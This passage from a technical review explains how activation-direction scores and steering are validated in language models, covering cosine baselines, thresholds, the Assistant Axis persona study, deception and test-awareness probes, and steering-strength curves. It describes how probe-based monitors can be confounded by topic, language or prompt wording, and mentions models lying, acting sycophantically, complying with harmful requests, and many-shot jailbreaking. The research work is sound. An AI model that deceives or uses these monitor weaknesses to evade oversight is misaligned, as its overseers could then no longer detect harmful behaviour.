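| 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

A steady low level of similarity and a short burst of high similarity can have the same mean. The maximum can be the same for a burst and a single stray token, and it tends to grow with the length of the text because more tokens give more chances of a high score. A windowed average distinguishes all three patterns, but it requires choosing a window size.

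Using only the last token of a finished text assumes that its activation retains the relevant information from earlier tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that each activation holds earlier context only in compressed and filtered form, so pooling across tokens can recover a signal that no single position retains. How much pooling helps depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for measuring environmental content, and the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content.

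One can also learn the weights. An attention probe has two trained vectors, q to decide how much each token counts and w to score it:

score = Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)(w · hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a version that first passes the activations through a small network. It notes that a new token does not require recomputing everything, because it only adds one term to each sum. The drawbacks are that q and w need labelled training data and that the result is no longer a similarity to one fixed direction.

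Averaging the cosine scores of several tokens can give a different result from averaging their activations and then scoring the average, whereas projections give the same result in either order. With v = (1, 0), the activations (30, 40) and (−3, 4) have cosine scores of 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero. Their average activation is (13.5, 22), whose cosine score is 0.52 because the longer activation contributes more to the average. Scoring each token first weights every token equally. It also keeps the individual scores, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) displays as a heatmap over the text.

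### What counts as a high score

A cosine score of 0.1 looks low on a scale that runs to 1, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it may be unusual. The natural starting point is the cosine between two random directions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, give the derivation. The squared entries of a vector of length one add up to 1, so with d entries each averages 1/d. The cosine of two such vectors is a sum of d products. Each product averages zero, because either sign is equally likely, and its square averages 1/d × 1/d. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

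variance = d × 1/d² = 1/d, and standard deviation = 1/√d

For d = 4,096, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and finds that more than 99.7 per cent of random pairs fall within three standard deviations, or between −0.047 and 0.047. Even the 0.048 threshold that one conditional steering method uses is just outside this range.

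However, real activations are not random, so this baseline makes ordinary scores look unusual. Patrawala and colleagues studied the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, and treated a cosine below −0.1 as a sign that one layer was partly undoing the previous layer's work. For random vectors, −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. They then compared each layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token, where no such correction could occur. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.1 only about three standard deviations from zero. The spread is wider because the contributions vary mostly within 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Random vectors with about 940 entries would show the same spread.

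*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether an attention head, one of the parallel units within attention, mostly passes on a token's own information. It computes the cosine between the head's output at a token and that token's input to the head, subtracts the cosine between the same output and the input from a random earlier token, and counts only the excess as evidence. The subtraction corrects for similarity that all tokens in the text share, but not for every source of unevenness.

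These comparisons use mismatched activations. One can also replace the direction and ask whether v does any better than a direction that means nothing. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds of substitute:

- **Random directions**, which preserve nothing about the model's activations except scale.
- **Random directions within the eight main directions of variation**, which preserve the activations' dominant shape.
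- **Sign-randomised directions**, which average the same pairwise differences as the real v after flipping the sign of each at random.

The sign-randomised direction is meant to be the strictest substitute, because it keeps everything about how v was built except which member of each pair showed the behaviour. But it can still be quite close to v. In the most steerable of Braun's datasets, each difference is about twice as long as the mean difference. If the parts that differ between pairs are unrelated to one another, a sign-randomised direction will typically have a cosine of around 0.5 or −0.5 with v, and adding more pairs will not bring this closer to zero. A sign-randomised direction may therefore score nearly as well as v only because it partly points the same way.

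The most useful way to set a threshold is to compare new scores with scores on ordinary text. This involves running the model on a large sample of the kind of text it will process, computing scores with the same layer, centring and pooling, and finding where a new score falls among these scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile will flag about one ordinary text in a hundred, whatever the distribution. The sample has to be large because, with 1,000 texts, that percentile depends on the ten highest scores.

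*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this on a large scale. It measured projections onto a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters the model can play, and took the 25th percentile across 912,000 responses as the lower limit of the normal range. The average response in the default persona also falls roughly at that value, because in many of the responses the model was playing another character. Among default responses alone, the same projection would be near the middle, so its percentile depends heavily on which responses are sampled.

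The sample must also include texts on which the direction scores low. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computed projections for its emotion directions over 47,274 documents that were not used to build them. Directions with a high cosine similarity to each other also tended to score high on the same tokens (a correlation of 0.91), which is good evidence that the directions are not specific to the text used to build them. But the study kept every token's score only for the documents where a direction scored highest, and kept summary statistics for the rest. A percentile calculated from the top documents alone would set the threshold far too high.

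Scores on ordinary text show how rare a given score is, but checking whether a threshold separates the behaviour from its absence requires labelled examples of both. Herbster and colleagues plotted the projections of such examples and found that dismissive and compassionate answers hardly overlapped from the early layers onwards. Honest and dishonest answers overlapped somewhat even at the best layers, so any threshold there will misclassify some responses.

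## Testing whether the score predicts the behaviour

To find out whether high scores occur with the behaviour, researchers run the model without intervening, score its activations, grade its answers separately, and compare the scores with the grades.

### Designing the test

A reasonable procedure goes as follows:

1. Fix the direction, the layer, the centring and the way of pooling tokens.
2. Collect outputs in which the behaviour ranges from absent to strong, on many subjects and with many wordings of the prompt.
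3. Score each output's activations.
4. Grade each output's behaviour without looking at the score.
5. Correlate scores with grades on outputs that played no part in building the direction.
6. Repeat the comparison within each topic, language and prompt format.

For a behaviour graded on a scale, the usual measure is the correlation coefficient. If sᵢ is the score of output i, bᵢ is its behaviour grade, and s̄ and b̄ are the averages, then

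r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The correlation r between the scores and the grades runs from −1 to 1. Its square, r², is the share of the variance in the grades that a straight-line prediction from the scores explains. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.

The grade usually comes from a judge model that reads the answer. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that rates a trait from 0 to 100. The grade is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to "70", 0.2 to "80", and the rest to words that aren't ratings, the grade is (0.6 × 70 + 0.2 × 80) / 0.8 = 72.5. Su, Zhou and colleagues discard the answer if the ratings have a total probability below 0.25.

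A judge's rating may depend on the same irrelevant features as the score. If warm phrasing raises both the score and the judge's rating of kindness, the two will agree even when the advice is unkind. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measures how a model's persona drifts in long coding sessions, therefore adds a check that needs no judge. It tells the model to output one command with no introduction or formatting, and a program checks whether the model complied. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that a free-form answer may reflect default helpfulness, social desirability or style instead of the trait. To avoid this, it makes the model choose between two equally sensible ways of acting, such as working from a loose arrangement or sorting everything into categories first.

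The held-out outputs should also come from differently worded prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. For each model, Noël paired each of six wordings that announce a test with each of six that suggest ordinary use, added them to identical tasks, and computed a difference of means for each of the 36 pairs. Directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Noël then measured how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary requests in four Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. Separation improved with size for one pair of wordings (r = 0.94), but worsened with size when only the "ordinary use" wording was changed (r = −0.82). Adding wordings made the comparison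 between models more reliable, while adding test items barely helped. For deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance to the choice of system prompt and only 2.5 per cent to the training data.

Another problem in Noël's case was that the test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real user requests, so the two sets also differed in format. A direction constructed to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial fraction of the separation reported in earlier studies. A control like this takes little work and shows how much of a result comes from the format.

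A score can reflect the instruction that produces a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. In one control, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted the same kind of response after honest and deceptive instructions. The responses made no claims that could be true or false, so none was a lie, but the probes still distinguished the two conditions. When the model gave its own answers in a game, such probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers. Anyone who builds a direction by telling a model to lie, then tests it the same way, may be measuring only the instruction.

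Topic can produce a strong correlation by itself. Here are six invented answers:

| Conversation | Scores | Grades for unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9, 10, 11 | 10, 20, 10 |
| Emotional support | 3, 4, 5 | 60, 70, 60 |

The correlation between the score and the behaviour is −0.95 over all six answers, but exactly 0 within each topic. The score therefore only separates the topics, which a list of keywords could also do, and doesn't predict which emotional-support answer will go wrong.

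### Building the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, a January 2026 study of the default assistant persona, is the largest test of this kind that also tracks scores through conversations. It used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to play it, and they combined each prompt with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic would answer differently. They also collected 1,200 responses to the same questions from the default persona, with either a neutral system prompt or none.

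A judge model then marked how fully each response played its role, because models sometimes refuse or keep describing themselves as an AI. For each role with enough successful responses, the researchers averaged the activations over all response tokens. At each layer, the axis is

average default activation − average of the fully played roles' activations

This direction is a difference of means. Its negative group is unusual because it contains hundreds of characters that have little in common except not being the assistant, rather than examples of one opposite behaviour. A high projection means that the activation lies towards the assistant end of the direction.

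The researchers also computed the first principal component of the role averages, which doesn't use the default persona. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 in every model. The default persona lay almost at one end of this component, near roles such as evaluator and reviewer, but well inside the range of roles on the other components. Resemblance to the assistant therefore seems to be a major way in which the models' characters differ, not just a contrast the researchers imposed. They still recommend the difference of means because the first component might mean something else in another model, and in Llama 3.1 70B it did not clearly pick out the assistant. *Many Are My Names* builds a similar direction and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the assistant.

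### Scores during conversations

To see how the score changes during conversations, the researchers had another language model play the user. They wrote five user profiles for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Each profile had 20 topics, giving 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated everything with three different models as the user.

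In coding and writing conversations, the score mostly stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it drifted towards the other characters and ended much lower. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. Gemma's score also drifted in some writing conversations, perhaps because the users wanted particular creative voices, and Llama's drifted most in philosophical ones.

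These curves compare projections across domains but include no grades for the answers, so they do not yet show whether the score predicts behaviour. Philosophical conversations also differ from coding ones in vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. The researchers controlled for subject when building the axis by asking every character the same questions, but the conversations have no such control. The drift could therefore come partly from a change of persona and partly from a change of topic.

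To find out what drives the score, they then converted 15,000 user messages into text embeddings and used regression to predict the score of the reply that followed. The message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the score, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in its change from the previous reply. Scores tended to be high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and low after messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular authorial voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner workings or experience.

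The researchers conclude that the score depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous value. The two figures don't quite establish this. Suppose a coding conversation has scores of 30, 31 and 29, and a therapy-like one has 10, 9 and 11. A message that reveals the topic then predicts the score almost perfectly, but it doesn't predict the changes, which are small fluctuations around each topic's level. A topic effect would therefore make the score easy to predict and its change hard to predict. The explanations could be separated by predicting each score from the message and the previous score together, or by placing the same message in conversations with different histories.

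One of their case studies suggests that the score can recover quickly. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its score fell. Ordinary requests for explanations later brought the score back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. This is a single conversation, but the score and the behaviour moved together in it.

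### Predicting harmful answers

In the study's main test of behaviour, the researchers measured the score before asking a harmful question. They combined prompts for the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to get 2,750 opening turns, and scored the model's first reply by its average projection. They then continued each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. A judge model decided which of the roughly 1.2 million second replies were harmful. On a sample of 200 responses in a related test, this judge had agreed with a human 91.6 per cent of the time.

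The first-turn score correlated with the share of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52. The researchers print these values as positive, but harm falls as the score rises, so they are best read as magnitudes. Squaring them shows that the score accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in the share of harmful replies.

This is a real relationship, and the design has two strengths. The judge grades a different reply from the one that supplies the score, so the wording of a single reply can't inflate both the grade and the score. Nobody fitted the axis to harmfulness, so the correlation can't come from overfitting to the judge's labels.

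However, the score is a weak predictor of the rate. Predicting the rate from the score instead of always guessing the average multiplies the typical error by √(1 − r²), a reduction of only 8 to 15 per cent. Most of the remaining error must come from real differences between the openings rather than chance, because each rate is an average over 440 replies, and a rate of 30 per cent would have a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. The score would be even worse at predicting whether a particular reply is harmful, because averaging removes the variation between questions.

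The p-value below 0.001 adds little reassurance beyond this, because the 2,750 openings come from only 275 roles. Ten openings that all ask the model to play a pirate, for example, are far from independent.

A single correlation also does not show the shape of the relationship. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, while those far from it did so at widely varying rates. Anthropic also states in its summary of the study that some distant personas, though not all, comply with harmful requests at substantial rates. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. An alarm triggered by low scores would catch many of the dangerous conversations, but also many harmless ones, such as those in which the model is playing a poet.

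### Why "angel" and "demon" get similar scores

Roles with similar scores can lead to different behaviour. In the clearest example, "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the model gives harmful answers more often as the demon.

In a toy space, each vector has two entries. The first stands for how assistant-like a character is, and the second for how benevolent it is. The axis is v = (1, 0).

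| Character | Activation | Projection | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Angel | (−3, 4) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Demon | (−3, −4) | −3 | −0.6 |

The angel and the demon have the same projection, norm and cosine score, and differ only in directions perpendicular to the axis, so no threshold on any of these three measures will separate them.

The way the researchers built the axis makes this likely. They averaged all the roles together, so the benevolent and malevolent characters partly cancel out. The average mainly reflects what the roles share, which is that none of them is the default assistant.

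*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between an assistant axis and the direction for refusing requests was −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model. The axis's cosine similarities with a random direction in the same models were −0.04 and 0.002. The assistant axis and the refusal direction are thus nearly perpendicular, so moving an activation along one hardly changes its projection onto the other. The axis therefore doesn't measure refusal directly, though playing a character could still affect refusal through later layers.

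The projection measures how far the model is from one character, the assistant, so it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of harmfulness or even of danger. In the researchers' interpretation, leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, and which traits appear depends on the character that replaces it. To predict harm, one would want at least a second direction, built by contrasting benevolent and malevolent characters that are equally unlike the assistant.

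### Comparing languages and models

Language can confound the score, just as topic can. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and projected the default persona in each language onto the English axis. The projection tended to be lower in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation 0.83). In all 30 languages other than English, the default persona's projection fell below the limit that the procedure in *The Assistant Axis* sets using English responses. A monitor with this limit would flag ordinary Swahili conversations as persona drift.

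Scores may be lower in other languages partly because the English direction fits them poorly. The Swahili axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the English one, while two separately built Swahili axes had 0.89 with each other, so noise explains little of the difference between the Swahili and English axes. But the lower scores might also reflect a weaker assistant persona, which would fit earlier work finding that harmful requests succeed more often in languages with less training text. A correlation pooled over languages can't distinguish these explanations, because language could affect the score and the harm separately. The test therefore has to be done within each language, preferably with that language's own axis.

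The same caution applies when comparing different versions of a model. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that described the users of AI assistants as helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves or simply completing tasks. All four kinds of training moved the model along the Assistant Axis, and the documents about exploitative users moved it farthest. The copies trained on those documents also expected less money back in trust games, and sent less to people, than the copies trained on documents about helpful users.

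Kumar and colleagues limited the model's drift from the assistant persona by activation capping, which keeps the projection from falling below a set value. The amounts sent barely changed, so although the score was correlated with the model's distrust, losing the persona didn't explain it. The score could still be a useful warning sign if the same training produced both the drift and the distrust.

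### Three measures of altruism in economic games

"Behaviour" can mean several things, such as what a model says and what it decides. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, March 2026) compares both with the score, using Qwen 2.5-7B and games that require a concrete decision. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model receives 100 dollars and chooses how much to give away.

To build an altruism direction, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas after instructions to be either selfless or self-interested. They kept the pairs that a judge model rated as clearly different and took the difference of means at layer 20 of 28. In the games, they recorded:

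- the average projection of the response's activations onto this vector,
- the judge's rating of how altruistic the response was, from 0 to 100,
- the decision itself, such as the number of dollars given.

When Sun and Zhang varied only the instructions, altruistic instructions led to higher projections, higher ratings and more generous choices than self-interested ones across six games. Games in which altruistic instructions produced higher ratings also had higher projections. But self-interested instructions gave much the same projections and ratings as no instruction at all. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that its activations may not represent selfishness as the opposite of altruism. In the second case, a low score would indicate a lack of altruism but would be little evidence of how selfish the model is.

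This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun and Zhang show averages for each kind of instruction but give no correlation coefficient for individual responses. The instructions also appear to be the ones used to build the vector, so the projection could partly reflect that the model was told to be altruistic, as with the deception probes above. The games were new, however, so the direction is not tied to the original dilemmas.

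The measures separated when Sun and Zhang added the vector to the activations instead of changing the instructions. Projection is no longer an independent measurement here, because adding the vector raises it automatically. The interesting comparison is between the rating and the choice:

| Vector and game | Judge's rating | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, Dictator Game | Rose | Average gift rose from 15 to as much as 55 dollars |
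| Altruism, Apology Game | Tripled | Payment rose by only half |
| Forgiveness, Trust Game after a betrayal | Rose | Became less forgiving |

In the Trust Game, the model decides how much to invest with a partner who kept everything last time. With the forgiveness vector at high strength, it talked about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around 30 dollars as a cautious first sign of trust. The judge found this very forgiving, but the model sent more without the vector, when it was more inclined to sympathise with the partner and dwell on the possible gains. With the vector, the model's choices also became less forgiving in a game about costly punishment and in one about choosing a partner.

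If a researcher had checked the forgiveness vector only against the judge, it would have looked successful. Kumar and colleagues report a similar gap in their larger model. After ten fair exchanges with an AI user, the copies trained on helpful and on exploitative users both predicted that they would get about 15 dollars back, but the copy trained on helpful users sent about 8.60 dollars, while the one trained on exploitative users sent about 3.70. A score meant to control decisions should be tested against the decisions themselves.

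Sun and Zhang's evidence comes from one fairly small model. A single judge model also selected the examples for the vector, rated the responses and extracted the decisions, so its biases could affect all three steps. They also found that a separate vector for expecting altruism from *others* shifted the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did. But the two vectors are only partly distinct, so a high altruism score may include some optimism about the other player. A simple test is still missing: sampling many responses without steering, using one game and one instruction, and correlating each projection with the number of dollars given.

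## How behaviour changes as steering strength rises

To test whether a direction v affects a behaviour, researchers add αv to the activations, vary the steering strength α, and plot how often the behaviour appears and how much the text degrades. They need this test because the score can correlate with the behaviour even if the direction has no effect on it. If the direction does have an effect, the behaviour should become more common as α rises above zero and less common as α falls below zero.

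### Measuring the effect at each strength

Researchers vary the steering strength α and keep everything else fixed, including the prompts, the layer and the tokens steered. Braun, for example, used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on multiple-choice questions and measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Braun then fitted a straight line through the average difference at each strength and took its slope as the behaviour's steerability.

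*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), also uses random vectors as a control, comparing each steering vector with ten random ones at the same strength.

Strengths from different studies are hard to compare. The sycophancy study tried values up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are shorter. Many researchers also add the difference of means without rescaling it to length one. If that difference has length 10, a strength of 3 moves the activation as far as a strength of 30 would with a vector of length one. The two theories below use the unscaled difference.

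### Why the curves have their shapes

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the curves mathematically for a simplified model. They assume that:

- each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts;
- each context contains tokens from only one concept;
- a token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others;
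- the model has one vector h per context, and a single matrix turns it into logits;
- training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly.

They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words. What the assumptions buy is an exact formula. Because a matrix turns h into logits, adding αv to h adds α times the difference between the average logits of the positive and negative contexts. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, so steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor:

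p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / (the sum of p(z′) exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′)

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. It is positive for the target concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others. Here is an invented vocabulary of four tokens, steered towards joy:

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
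|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| happy | 2 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| table | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| gloomy | −1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both joy words | | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

**The probability of most single tokens rises and then falls.** A token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. In the table, the average passes the M of "table" at α ≈ 0.1 and that of "happy" at α ≈ 1.6, but it can never pass that of "delighted", which has the highest M. The target's tokens always peak later than the others, so there can be a range of strengths at which they are common but the probability is not yet concentrated on one or two of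 them.

**The target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve.** As α increases, the concept's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for total probability p, rise at a rate equal to the average M of its own tokens minus the average M of all other tokens. This difference is always positive, so p never falls. If the difference stays roughly constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line, and p follows an S-shaped curve because it must stay between 0 and 1.

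Suppose that the log-odds rise by exactly 1 per unit of α, starting from a probability of 0.10:

| α | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 0.98 |

The three equal steps add 35, 41 and 12 percentage points. On a prompt where the behaviour starts at a probability of 0.001, the same strengths raise it only to 0.007, 0.05 and 0.29. A flat curve at small α may therefore mean that the behaviour started out very rare, not that the direction has no effect.

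Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability of most other concepts returns to its unsteered value at large α, but under their formula it approaches zero, as it does for "table".

**Prediction error grows with α² near zero.** They measure error by cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × Var(M) × α²

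where Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's predicted tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because training has already brought the error to its minimum, where the slope is zero. The variance appears because only differences in M matter: multiplying every token's probability by the same factor would change nothing. Doubling a small α thus quadruples the damage, but the damage starts out tiny. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms general performance. That follows for a perfectly trained model. A real chat model isn't at the exact minimum for web text, so a small push could in principle reduce its error.

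**In real transformers, the output no longer depends on the prompt when α is very large.** After steering, the final activation is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add. Those layers normalise their input before using it, so R(α) stays bounded as αv grows. The model normalises again before computing logits, which leaves only the direction of v. Every prompt then gives the same next-token probabilities, and the cross-entropy levels off.

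### Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, including a one-layer network they had trained and versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. Gemma 3 12B generated 500 texts expressing each concept. The negative examples were usually 500 texts that the model to be steered had generated from an empty prompt.

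The cross-entropy results fit the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy rose as the steering strength α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. With the "evil" vector, accuracy also fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

At middle and late layers, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. The tokens that dominated at α = 200 included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy and "cardiovascular" for medicine. Each plot shows only the eight tokens most likely at α = 200, so the sample is small and selected. When the researchers steered an intermediate layer, the dominant tokens were generally not those with the highest M. They were when the researchers steered the final layer, which makes sense because the simplified model has no layers after the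 steered one.

The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but the researchers call this prediction only "partially verified". The misfits were:

- Steering early layers gave erratic curves and often promoted unrelated tokens.
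- Llama 2 behaved less consistently than the other models.
- "Lying" gave messier curves than easier concepts such as joy.
- At some strengths, the likeliest token was a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated into punctuation.
- For "evil" on Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise.

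The choice of judge mattered less as long as the judge could follow instructions. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, while a small base model was unreliable. The predicted patterns also appeared with only ten texts on each side.

### Why the behaviour often peaks and then declines

The judge in these tests had to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a string of violent words would count as evil. Researchers who use stricter criteria often find that the behaviour declines at high steering strengths.

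Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model rated how fully each answer expressed the trait. The ratings peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few behaviours, mainly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths.

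The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (r = −0.045). The predictors that Braun found also take into account how widely the examples scatter, so this result does not necessarily contradict them.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives counts that help explain the peak. It steered a model towards harmful answers and counted how many of 313 responses were both harmful and coherent:

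| α | Harmful and coherent | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

At α = 1, all 313 responses were coherent and only one was harmful. At α = 3, only 63 were coherent, but 40 of those were harmful. The tendency towards harm had therefore not weakened, but most responses were too incoherent to count. At α = 5, only four were coherent. The number of coherent, harmful responses peaks because the tendency towards harm rises in an S-shaped curve while the share of coherent responses falls.

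### How steering combines with examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt also change behaviour. If a prompt contains 50 questions answered as a psychopath would answer them, the model becomes more likely to answer the next one the same way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and examples both change the same log-odds, those of the model following a given concept, such as a psychopathic persona, instead of its default. They call this the model's belief in the concept, though they measure the probability of an answer.

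The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + log(probability of the evidence under the concept / probability under the default)

Steering changes the first term. If the concept corresponds to a direction, its log-odds are a linear function of the activation, so adding αv raises them by aα whatever the prompt contains. Because this shift doesn't depend on the evidence, it acts like a change in the starting odds.

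Examples change the second term. For an ideal reasoner, each matching example would add the same amount. Earlier experiments found that language models gain less from each further example, with the nth one contributing roughly in proportion to n^(−k). Adding up N such contributions gives a total that grows roughly as N^(1−k). The full model is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−k)

where b is the starting log-odds without steering or examples, and a, b, γ and k are numbers fitted to data. (Bigelow and colleagues write m for the steering strength and use α for the exponent k.)

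The formula makes three predictions. At a fixed strength, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve in N^(1−k). With a fixed number of examples, it follows an S-shaped curve in α. And because the two effects add up, steering changes how many examples it takes for the target concept to overtake the default, which happens when the log-odds reach zero:

N* = (−(aα + b)/γ)^(1/(1−k))

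With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, this becomes N* = (4 − α)². The model needs 16 examples without steering, 9 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 2. At α = −1 it needs 25, so steering against the behaviour delays it but does not prevent it. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and the persona would answer "yes" to half of them. The researchers put 0 to 128 answered questions in the prompt, varied the steering strength, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination, which gave 725 averages per persona. They fitted the formula's four numbers to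 the results at most of the steering strengths and predicted the results at the rest.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97. Predictions and results also correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. That correlation was 0.96 for a task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits that the models already expressed readily, such as an interest in science.

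This is a good fit for a formula with only four adjustable numbers, but it is less impressive because most of the held-out strengths lay between fitted ones and many averages were close to 1, which is easy to predict once there are enough examples. The fit is also better evidence that the two effects add than that the Bayesian interpretation is right, because any process that adds both to the log-odds would give the same curves. The formula doesn't describe individual prompts, some of which may respond in the opposite direction, as about a third of Braun's questions did.

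The formula works only within a limited range. Beyond strengths of about ±3, or ±1.5 for the two nihilism personas, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. This could be because the output no longer depended on the prompt. The model would then give every question the same mix of "yes" and "no", which would match the persona's answer half the time on average. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

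Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extend the formula to larger strengths. They assume that activations from ordinary text lie in a limited region and that later layers work less well on activations outside it. A factor D(α), between 0 and 1, represents this loss:

log-odds = (aα + c) D(α) + b

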